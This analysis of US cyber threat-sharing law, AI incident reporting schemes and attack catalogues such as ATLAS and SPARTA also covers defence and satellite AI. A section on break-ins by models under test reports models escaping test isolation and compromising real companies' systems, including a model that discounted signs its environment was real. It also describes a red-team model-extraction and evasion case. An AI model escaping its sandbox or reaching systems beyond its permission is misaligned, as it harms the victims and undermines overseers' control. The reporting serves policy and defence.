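| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under a stopgap law |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap |

The last of these extensions came in a short-term funding package, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 September in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December the House introduced another, which would keep the Act in force until 19 March 2027, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*. Neither chamber had passed it at that point.

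A lapse does not make sharing illegal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised clients that the Act still protected information they had shared before it expired, but not new exchanges. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* warned that the risk had grown, particularly for sharing between private companies. As a partial fallback, Mayer Brown pointed to an older antitrust policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Such a statement can reassure two aircraft makers that the government is unlikely to prosecute them for comparing malicious addresses, but it would not stop a third aircraft maker from suing them.

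Lawyers' advice shows how a lapse in the law might slow sharing even if nobody sued. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) told companies to examine their sharing relationships immediately and decide whether they could continue. It also advised them to prepare for another lapse. A large contractor can ask its own lawyers to do this every few months, but a small satellite company would have to pay for the advice and might find it cheaper to stop sharing until Congress decided whether to renew the law.

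### What the lapses did to sharing

The little public evidence available suggests that the damage has been modest so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the law lacked a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

His view deserves attention because he runs a sharing body, but its members had already committed to sharing, so they are the companies least likely to stop over a six-week gap. He would not have seen the effect on a drone start-up that never joined an ISAC because its lawyer disliked the uncertainty. For AI, the absence of such companies may matter more than a pause among established members, since many of the companies that label data or train models for the military are new to threat sharing.

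Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the same year, which he attributed to cuts in federal staff and funding. An aircraft maker that received fewer warnings in 2026 would therefore struggle to tell how much of the drop came from the legal uncertainty.

### The dispute over renewal

On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups, including representatives of aviation, telecommunications and technology companies, asked Congress to renew the law for ten years in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, quotes their argument that AI can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed". The groups wrote that defenders therefore have to warn each other faster, and will do so only if they are certain of their legal position. This is a good argument about ordinary software flaws, but the passages Starks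 quotes are about attackers who use AI, not attacks on AI systems. The groups also gave no figures for how much the lapses had slowed anyone down.

The Trump administration's senior cyber officials have also asked for a straightforward extension. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the defence bill, but the Senate did not. *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that repeated short-term extensions make it harder to update the law for AI, because neither industry nor government knows how long the current framework will last.

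Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants a free-speech provision to go with it. He says his amendment would make it illegal for the government to restrict speech by sending the FBI to threaten social media companies. He mainly objects to the agency CISA, and regards its contacts with those companies under President Biden as censorship of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that the agency had infringed free speech.

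Paul's case for tying the two together is mostly that it gives him leverage. Industry and both parties want to renew the Act, so he has bargaining power that he would not have with a separate speech bill. He would lose it for ten years if he agreed to a renewal without conditions. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the Act with the agency. The Act's text supports Peters, since it protects companies that share technical information and excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat. Paul's concern about what officials may say to social media companies remains, but Congress could settle that in a separate law.

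Peters has introduced two bills to renew the Act for ten years. One would leave the Act unchanged. The other, written during the first lapse, would also have protected companies retroactively for what they shared while the law was out of force. A House committee unanimously approved a ten-year bill from its chairman, Andrew Garbarino. According to WilmerHale, that bill would make only minor changes for AI.

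Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal, which would give Congress time to write better definitions. For companies that build military AI, this has an advantage over renewing the Act unchanged for ten years. They need to know whether the Act covers a model's failure to recognise a truck, and an unchanged renewal would leave that unclear until 2035. Congress could amend the Act at any time, but it would have less reason to with the next deadline years away.

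The obstacle may soon be smaller. Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's bill to renew the law unchanged, is expected to lead the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027.

The administration has meanwhile tried to encourage sharing without new legislation. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that an AI task force discussed ways to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that on 7 December the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and encourage companies to share more voluntarily. Neither step can replace the Act, because only Congress can tell courts to dismiss a lawsuit. If the Act lapsed, companies would also lose its ban on regulators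 using new reports against them, just as regulators were asking for more reports.

### What defence contractors would keep

Some defence contractors have a separate protection that does not expire with the 2015 Act. Sections 391 and 393 of title 10 of the US Code, which cover parts of the duty to report intrusions to the Pentagon, protect a contractor from lawsuits for complying with the official reporting procedures. A contractor loses this protection if it commits wilful misconduct while complying.

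The protection covers contractors with a security clearance (section 393) and those the Pentagon has designated as critical to military transport or logistics (section 391). Large aircraft makers would normally qualify, but the labelling company might not, because it may have no clearance. In that case, it could not rely on either section if someone sued it over its compulsory report.

The Pentagon's regulations would still protect a reporting contractor's name and trade secrets. Officials could also try to keep a report out of public-records releases under the general exemption for confidential business information, but they would have to show that the exemption applied.

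During a lapse, even the largest contractor would lose protection for exchanges with other companies. If an aircraft maker told ND-ISAC or a rival about a tampered software library, sections 391 and 393 would not protect it, because it would not be reporting to the Pentagon. A lapse therefore puts pressure on contractors to report to the Pentagon and share less with each other. For AI, the extra reporting would not make up for the lost sharing, because the company that needs a warning first is often another supplier working on the same model.

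### Confidential meetings: CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 Act protects information that companies pass on, but government and industry also need to discuss what to do with it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public and open their records. Satellite operators could not safely discuss their unpatched weaknesses under those conditions.

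From 2006 the Department of Homeland Security avoided the problem with the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework that let officials and representatives of critical industries meet in private. The department exempted CIPAC from the 1972 law, using a power that Congress had given it. The defence industrial base had a council that worked within CIPAC, as did a working group on space systems that CISA set up in 2021.

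The department abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Companies could still send indicators to the government, and officials could still brief companies. The legal difficulty arose when several companies met with officials to give collective advice, such as on which weakness in satellite ground stations to fix first. A company's lawyers might reasonably tell it to stay away from such a meeting, or to attend and say little.

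CIPAC's replacement is called ANCHOR-CI. To do the same job, it needs a similar exemption from the open-meeting rules and members who understand the systems. The second condition is harder to meet for AI than it was for older technology, because a council of satellite operators and aircraft makers may include nobody who has trained a recognition model, and the model's supplier may not belong to any critical industry's council. Private meetings do not protect participants from lawsuits, so companies would also want the 2015 Act in force.

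### What GAO's experts asked for

On 20 November 2026, three weeks before the Act was due to expire, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity*, a study based partly on a multi-day meeting of experts. Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders who use AI.

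According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts in the study saw uncertainty about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. They also thought threats specific to AI were difficult to report under a law that predates generative AI, and they wanted long-term protection from lawsuits. GAO did not mention that the existing protection was about to expire.

GAO turned the discussion into 16 policy options but does not recommend any of them. One is to improve the sharing of threat information. Another is to make cybersecurity requirements more consistent, which would help contractors that now report the same event several times. The study is mainly about attackers and defenders using AI as a tool, so the experts' concerns apply most directly to cases such as an AI program that monitors a satellite operator's network and misses an intruder. Others could learn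 from such a case only if the operator admitted that its defences had failed, and possibly that a supplier's product was at fault.

The experts also found that defenders have no widely accepted way to evaluate what generative AI can do in attack or defence, which limits what better legal protection could achieve. Two satellite operators could be free to share everything about their AI monitoring tools and still be unable to compare results because they had tested the tools differently. GAO's list includes more testing environments for AI. If operators ran the same tests there, they could exchange results without first suffering an attack.

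## Reporting AI incidents: the JCDC playbook and the proposed AI-ISAC

In January 2025 the cyber agency CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains whom US companies can tell about an attack on their AI and what to include in the report. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans for and responds to attacks together with industry, led the work. Six months later the White House proposed the AI-ISAC, a dedicated information-sharing body for AI, and in October 2026 it created a task force that also seeks incident reports. Officials designed all three mainly for civilian industry.

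### The exercises behind the playbook

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, talking through an imaginary attack on an AI system. CISA described it as the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector. OpenAI, Nvidia, Palantir and the data-labelling company Scale AI took part, as did the Pentagon, the NSA and the FBI. CISA's list of participants includes no aircraft maker or satellite operator. British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

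The lessons from the exercise were basic. Clayton Romans, then the JCDC's associate director, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that it helped CISA work out whom to call at each company after an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to call in government. These contacts are more useful than they sound, as the NSA's quick help to Viasat in 2022 showed.

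Romans also wanted the AI companies that were new to working with the agency to agree with its older partners on what an AI incident is. He included both attacks on AI systems and threats to other systems built by AI. By that definition, a break-in to a satellite scheduling program could be an AI incident if an AI had written the program.

Scale AI hosted a second exercise later in 2024. This time the participants included companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, and they tested a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

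Such exercises let participants practise responding to an attack on AI but give them little practice at noticing one, because the organisers normally tell everyone that an attack is under way. A drone crew whose detector misses a few trucks would get no such warning and would have to work out for itself that an attack might be the cause.

### What the playbook asks for

CISA wrote the playbook for companies that develop, supply or use AI, and reporting under it is voluntary. A company uses the checklists to describe what happened, how staff noticed, which parts of the AI system the attack affected and how it has responded. The company can add technical traces and say how widely CISA may share the report.

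CISA's analysts can then compare the report with others, warn organisations at risk, pass the information to partner agencies or publish an advisory. In its January 2025 announcement, CISA says the playbook explains the actions the agency "may take" after a report, so a company can't count on a particular response or on getting one by a certain date.

A report sent through CISA's official channels can also qualify for the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits, but one sent directly to the NSA generally would not.

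The labelling company that found tanks in its data marked as trucks must report to the Pentagon within 72 hours, so a second report to CISA would be extra work. But the Pentagon's analysts mainly serve defence contractors, whereas CISA could warn a civilian mapping company that the same intruder may have accessed its systems too. The labelling company could probably send CISA the intruder's IP address and a description of the login, but it would need permission to send the Air Force's photographs.

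An air force squadron would normally report a misbehaving model up its own chain of command, and CISA would hear of it only if the Pentagon passed the report on.

The agency promised to update the playbook regularly, but it is unclear whether it has. It has since lost about a third of its workforce, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026).

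### The proposal for an AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. The center would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

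The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, objected soon afterwards. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and the ISACs exchange information through a national council. The government can already send the existing ISACs any intelligence it has about AI threats.

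The last point is hard to answer. A new center would not declassify anything, and an agency reluctant to share with the Space ISAC would probably be just as reluctant to share with an AI-ISAC.

The comparison with phishing is weaker. It works for attackers who use AI, the subject of most of the IT-ISAC's article, but works badly for attacks on AI. A bank, a hospital and an air force may all run versions of the same model, and when somebody finds a way to make that model fail, all three need to know. Their sector ISACs understand banking, medicine and defense, but each would need someone who can judge whether a report on poisoned weights applies to its members' versions. Few people can do that, and a dozen small centers are unlikely to hire one each. A dedicated center could bring the specialists together and have model developers as members.

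However, an AI-ISAC would start with no members and no record of keeping secrets. The Space ISAC's analysts can persuade a victim to talk in confidence because they have done it before. Companies might also have to pay dues to another center and read another stream of alerts, many of them duplicates. The IT-ISAC has its own reason to argue against a new center, since it already serves some of the companies that would join.

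On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said government and industry were still discussing the proposed AI-ISAC and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and said the most important part was to balance government and industry leadership. He also wanted to design the center so that companies would not feel they had to found a rival group later. He gave no launch date, and it is unclear whether the memo has gone any further.

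One of the options could be a small team of AI analysts that serves all the existing ISACs and has no members of its own. This is a guess, because the public accounts do not describe the options, but such a team would address most of the IT-ISAC's complaint. The Space ISAC's watch center could ask the team whether a paper on fooling cloud detectors matters to Space ISAC members, and would still decide whom to warn.

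Another proposal would make the AI-ISAC more like other ISACs. An August 2026 report urged the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). AI companies would then have a government agency responsible for them and access to more federal services.

Aircraft makers could join an AI-ISAC fairly easily, because the defence industrial base is a critical infrastructure sector. A satellite company might get the alerts through the Space ISAC. Both would gain most from hearing about flaws in general-purpose models and shared software libraries, which civilians will usually find first. They could share much less themselves, because descriptions of military failures might be classified or subject to export controls. For example, a contractor could rarely tell commercial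 members how a combat drone's detector had failed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A week earlier, Trump had said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord that would in effect let them police themselves.

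*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also told AI developers to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120-day clock started in mid-October, it will end in mid-February 2027.

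Clayton said the task force's members had set up three subcommittees. One works with the companies that run infrastructure, another deals with incident reporting and response, and the third examines law enforcement. On 12 November the task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Michael, one of its vice chairs, spoke about national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, reported that the task force had discussed these ideas but adopted no rule.

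The task force could therefore receive reports both from victims, such as a power company that somebody had attacked with AI, and from developers whose own models had done something dangerous. It would need to ask them different questions, because the power company can describe the damage but may not know whether a person or a program caused it, let alone which model was involved.

CISA, which wrote the playbook and has spent years building contacts with infrastructure companies, was absent from the announcement. The next day, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described the agency as "nowhere to be seen". A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the task force could stumble without CISA when it tried to work with infrastructure operators.

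There may be a practical reason for leaving CISA out. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who said in May that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats were changing, but lacked "the bench strength" to take part. However, the administration itself had cut CISA's staff, and a task force that has no working relationship with a water company can't create one by asking for reports.

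Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton on 17 November, urging the task force to convene CISA, AI developers, security companies and others. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, and Rounds is the Republican who chairs the armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity. In their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they name defence contractors' supply chains as a priority.

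The senators also propose a national challenge to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a serious flaw and protecting against it, including in defence supply chains. An independent measurement of that time would be useful because so few sharing schemes publish any results. The measurement could stop once users had installed a fix or blocked the attack if the flaw was in ordinary software, but for a drone's recognition model it should probably continue until the air force had retested the retrained model in flight.

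Military operators are better represented in this arrangement than in the playbook or the AI-ISAC. The Pentagon has a vice chair on the task force, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. An air force that found a dangerous flaw in a commercial model could raise it with people able to call the developer's chief executive the same day. This would work for a single grave case but not for the many small reports that come in daily. The sectors named at the November discussion were banking, energy and emergency services, not defence.

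### A fusion center for classified threats

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the gap is between classified intelligence and the companies that build the most capable models. In July 2026 she proposed an AI threat fusion center. The term comes from US policing, where analysts from several agencies share information in fusion centers.

The main evidence in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) is a dispute between the government and Anthropic the month before. On 12 June the government forced the company to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they could help hackers. Anthropic said the trigger was a narrow way around the model's safeguards that did not work in general. Access returned on 30 June after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which officials and the company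 made up the rules as they went because they had no shared set of facts.

She expects the next such dispute to be harder. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and agencies are used to sharing information about them, at least when it is unclassified. No comparable channel exists for biological weapons attacks, which are very rare. To judge whether its model could help a foreign weapons programme, a developer needs to know what that programme lacks, and the agencies that know this keep it highly classified. Developers and agencies would need to build the necessary trust before a crisis.

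Three think tanks have made similar recommendations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share national security intelligence with leading developers. CNAS has called for more information sharing with the AI industry.

Hersman is concerned with people who misuse powerful models rather than enemies who attack the AI in an aircraft, but one part of her reasoning applies to both. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign laboratory has defeated a certain kind of detector, while only the supplier knows which aircraft use it. If security-cleared staff from both worked in one room, they could compare these facts without revealing either in a public warning.

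A fusion center could give executives classified information that they are not allowed to share with their engineers, as the 2022 satellite briefing did. To avoid this, it would also need people who can turn that information into instructions that uncleared engineers can follow. A small firm that labels a drone's training images cannot afford to have staff cleared, as leading AI companies can, and it may have no place in a center built around the largest developers.

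### Break-ins by models under test

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. None of the existing forms fit these incidents well.

Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted signs that the environment was real. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

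The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets for developers. OpenAI said that in July its models had escaped the isolation of an internal test and compromised parts of its own research systems and of Hugging Face's. Hugging Face said separately that an autonomous AI agent had reached its production systems, some internal data sets and some credentials. Understanding the incident required information from both companies, because OpenAI knew what it had asked its models to do and Hugging Face knew what an intruder had touched.

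Published accounts still differ on whose models were responsible. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's statement about its own models, while Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, says models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face. A military contractor that had downloaded a model from Hugging Face would want to know whose models broke in, because it might be testing one of them itself.

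The incidents suggest what a useful report should contain. This list is based on what readers would have needed in the summer, and no agency has adopted it.

| What the report should say | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| Which model and version acted, and which safeguards the testers had switched off | Anyone who runs the same model |
| What people asked the model to do, and what they told it about its surroundings | Researchers who study why it went further |
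| Who set up the test network, issued the credentials and watched the run | Other organisations that run similar tests |
| Which outside systems the model reached, and when | Victims, who can search their logs |
| How the developer found out, and when it told the victims | Officials who judge whether monitoring works |
| Whether the model does it again when testers repeat the run safely | Customers who must decide whether to keep using it |

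The first and third items matter because the word "rogue" can hide ordinary mistakes. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, told a House committee on 2 December that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People designed the test environments, handed out the credentials and supervised the runs. He and the evaluation group METR have also said that developers deliberately lowered their safeguards for the tests. An air force that uses the same model with its safeguards on may face a smaller risk, but it can tell only if the report gives the settings.

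Reports should also separate what a model did from what anyone thinks it intended. In their letter, Cantwell and Rounds mention a test in which researchers at the AI company Cohere saw a Chinese Qwen model attempt an unauthorised connection to a server in China, but they add that this does not establish deliberate malice. A satellite company that saw the same thing in its ground software should report the server's address and the data involved, and leave the motive to investigators.

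Liability makes the third item the hardest to get. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prosecutors must show that somebody intended to enter a computer without permission. In many of the 2026 cases, no person had asked for a break-in, so the developers may have committed no crime. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack. Prosecutors could then use a developer's honest account of who configured the test as evidence, so the developer's lawyers would want to keep that account as short as possible.

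Congress could require incident reports. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called for mandatory reporting of serious incidents and access for independent evaluators. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fall short, and doubted that a rule that takes two or three years to write would still fit the technology. His doubt is reasonable for detailed technical standards, but much less so for a requirement to report the model, the victim and the date.

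A legal duty to report would work better with some protection for those who comply, such as the House's May draft of the defence bill gives to good-faith reports. Developers would still be liable to the victim for the damage. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, ANCHOR-CI, the new framework for private meetings, omits liability protections that the old one had, so the meetings may help less than companies hoped.

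The armed forces have had little part in this debate. The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled a hearing for 10 December, *Not If, But When*, on the country's readiness for a major AI incident. The four listed witnesses come from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute.

Yet the same accident could easily happen in a military programme. Suppose a contractor tests an AI agent that books time on ground antennas for military satellites, and the agent gets out of the test network and into a commercial operator's booking system. The operator sees a strange login and tells the Space ISAC, whose analysts start looking for a foreign hacker. A week later the contractor finds the agent's activity in its own logs. The Pentagon's 72-hour clause may not require the contractor to report it, since nobody has touched the restricted information on its network. If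 the contractor does report to the Pentagon or CISA, an analyst would need both its report and the operator's to see from the times and network addresses that they describe the same event.

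## Common catalogues and formats for describing attacks

Analysts can match two reports of the same event only if the reports describe it in comparable terms. If a contractor writes that its scheduling agent "left the test environment" and a satellite operator records the same event as an "unauthorised login", software that searches for duplicates will not match the two reports.

Attacks on AI are especially likely to have several names because people from several fields study them. For example, some engineers say "model extraction" and others say "model stealing" for the same attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, has tables matching its names to those in two other lists. The CVE list gives each flaw in ordinary software a public number, so two companies can quickly check that they mean the same one. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat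 Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found no widely accepted standard for categorising weaknesses in AI. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises the government on space systems, says that designers, operators and security analysts have also often lacked a common language for attacks in orbit.

On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues published a new draft of the NIST taxonomy. The draft concentrates on AI agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December. Agreed definitions help, but an engineer who reads the definition of an evasion attack still won't know who has carried one out or how, so security specialists have also built catalogues of attacks.

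### ATLAS: a catalogue of attacks on AI

MITRE, which runs the CVE list, also publishes ATLAS, a free catalogue of attacks on AI. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks. In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, a technique is a way of achieving it, and a case study lists, in order, the techniques used in one attack.

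In one case study, from 2020, Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) targeted an internal model that decided which requests for cloud resources to approve. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains that the team queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. In ATLAS, the queries belong to the tactic "AI Model Access" and the copy to "AI Attack Staging". The last step is a technique called "Evade AI Model". A company that sells satellite image analysis could use the case to ask whether its staff would notice a customer sending that many queries.

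ATLAS has grown quickly. The figures below come from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), which is an archived copy of MITRE's data. The latest number of case studies comes from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | 57 |

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so the current figures are probably higher. ATLAS takes 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK because an intruder who is still looking for the model behaves much like any other intruder.

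The two catalogues have begun to overlap. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the additions to ATT&CK on 13 October. They include prompt injection, according to the Japanese report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Two analysts could therefore label the same prompt injection with entries from different catalogues, and their software would need a table linking those entries.

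### How MITRE handles incident reports

In autumn 2024 MITRE and a group of companies started an AI incident sharing scheme alongside ATLAS. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE develops ATLAS with companies through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) lists the information worth sharing as the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

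MITRE removes sensitive details and the sender's identity from incident reports, then shares them with a community of trusted contributors, who see more than the public does. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati said the reporting form has few required fields so that more people will use it.

Removing the sender's name protects a satellite operator less than it protects a bank, because so few operators fly similar models. The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank for supporting the latest work are mostly banks, technology companies and security firms. They include the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton but no aircraft maker or satellite operator, so a sender from either industry would be trusting a community of mostly outsiders. Some senders might prefer that, since outsiders are not their competitors.

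It is unclear how many reports MITRE has received. In its plans for 2025, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v2* (2025) promised faster sharing of anonymised incidents and reproducible vulnerability reports. By May 2026 the project had helped produce a first "rapid response report" on an emerging incident.

### SPARTA: a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft

The Aerospace Corporation's *Space Attack Research & Tactic Analysis (SPARTA)* uses the same arrangement of tactics and techniques to catalogue attacks on spacecraft. In November 2026 it had nine columns with 87 technique entries in total. The entries cover traditional ways of attacking satellites as well as cyberattacks, and all the information is unclassified.

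Describing a single attack may require all three catalogues. An intruder might steal a password from a ground station's office network, send the satellite a command and replace its image-recognition model. ATT&CK describes the theft, SPARTA the command and ATLAS the replacement of the model. Analysts who know only one catalogue would probably be precise about the step it covers and vague about the others.

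SPARTA originally covered the spacecraft and its radio links, which left out the route the KA-SAT attackers used. Version 4.0 adds ground systems. The Aerospace Corporation's *Ground Segment Cyber Defenses* divides ground operations into six areas, such as mission control and ground stations, and breaks these down into functions. For each group of functions, it gives representative ATT&CK techniques and defences that work against them. An operator applies a baseline set of defences and adds stronger ones where a break-in would do the most harm. The full technical report tests the method on the KA-SAT attack.

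The Department of Homeland Security has backed two other additions, according to Via Satellite's *DHS Promotes Latest Space Cybersecurity Research in SPARTA* (2026). The first, a set of "indicators of behavior" added in April 2025, is meant to help a satellite detect threats on board. Behavioural indicators suit space because an attacker with stolen credentials can send valid commands and leave no malicious file to fingerprint. One might describe commands that arrive when no ground station has a scheduled contact. The second, added in March 2026, is a method of ranking countermeasures. ExecutiveGov reported in June that open-source threat detectors would follow within months, but it is unclear whether they have.

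### STIX, TAXII and the space extension

Catalogues give attacks names, but exchanging reports automatically also requires a common format. STIX is a standard language for describing threats, usually written in a structured text format called JSON. A STIX file consists of linked objects. One object might describe a malicious address, another the program that contacts it, and a third the technique involved, which can be an ATLAS entry because MITRE also publishes its ATLAS data in STIX form. TAXII is a protocol designed to carry STIX between computers, according to *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression* by OASIS Open, the standards organisation responsible for both. With TAXII, a satellite operator's software can regularly check a server for new warnings and pass any malicious addresses to a firewall without anyone retyping them.

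Exact matching works well for an address or a file's fingerprint, but less well for a tampered model, because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest "fuzzy" fingerprints, which stay similar when files are similar and already help analysts find variants of malicious software. They might help detect a slightly altered copy of a known malicious model, but researchers still have to design and test such indicators for AI.

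STIX has few terms for space. The Space ISAC therefore helped found SATIS, an OASIS committee that began work in October 2024. Its members include the NSA, CISA, MITRE and Northrop Grumman. Under its charter, OASIS Open's *Space Automated Threat Intelligence Sharing (SATIS) Technical Committee* (2024), the committee will extend STIX to cover space systems and radio interference. The charter gives unusual frequency use and abnormal power consumption as examples of signs that operators could report.

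The committee's public record shows preparatory work but no finished standard. In March 2025 a MITRE member uploaded a reference document on sharing space indicators (O'Neill, 2025, *Enhancing Space System Security*). That summer members voted on six maintenance changes to the committee's shared files. A year after the committee began, the Space ISAC's staff were still asking members to bring examples of existing standards to a meeting (DuBois, 2025, *October 23, 2025, SATIS TC Meeting*). After that meeting, Relitz (2025, *STIX Extension Policy document*) referred to the SATIS extensions "that will be created". It is unclear whether the committee has published a draft since, and it has not set a date for the standard.

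Standards committees are often slow, and volunteers who meet for about an hour at a time will not write a standard quickly. The charter also doesn't mention AI. Of the two examples, abnormal power consumption would be little help against an evasion attack, because a model uses about as much power to give a wrong answer as a right one.

### A worked example: a satellite that discards clear pictures

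This invented example again uses an imaging satellite whose trained model discards cloudy pictures on board. Over three weeks the satellite discards 14 of its 15 pictures of one area, although weather satellites show clear skies. The operator switches the model off for one pass and sees an unfamiliar pattern on the ground. In tests, the model labels pictures containing the pattern as cloudy.

The table shows what a useful record would contain and where each item fits in the existing standards.

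| Field | Entry | Existing place for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 3 to 24 September 2026 | STIX, times of observation |
| Sender | Operator A | STIX, identity |
| System attacked | Image computer on an imaging satellite | STIX in part; SATIS plans space-specific types |
| Method | "Evade AI Model" | ATLAS technique |
| Effect on the mission | Loss of usable pictures of one area | SPARTA, impact |
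| How staff noticed | Discards did not match the weather | MITRE's incident scheme |
| Model file | Fingerprint matches the file the operator released | STIX, file fingerprint |
| Model version | Cloud filter B, version 4.2 | STIX, software version |
| Model's origin | Retrained from public model C | None |
| Training data lineage | Public collection D and 20,000 of the operator's pictures, with no sign of tampering | None |
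| Sensor conditions | Near-infrared, 5 metres per pixel, low sun, camera tilted 20 degrees | None |
| Failure | Cloud score above 0.9 on 14 of 15 passes | None |
| Test | 200 images that reproduce the error | None |
| Workaround | Send down 2% of discarded pictures for checking | STIX, course of action |
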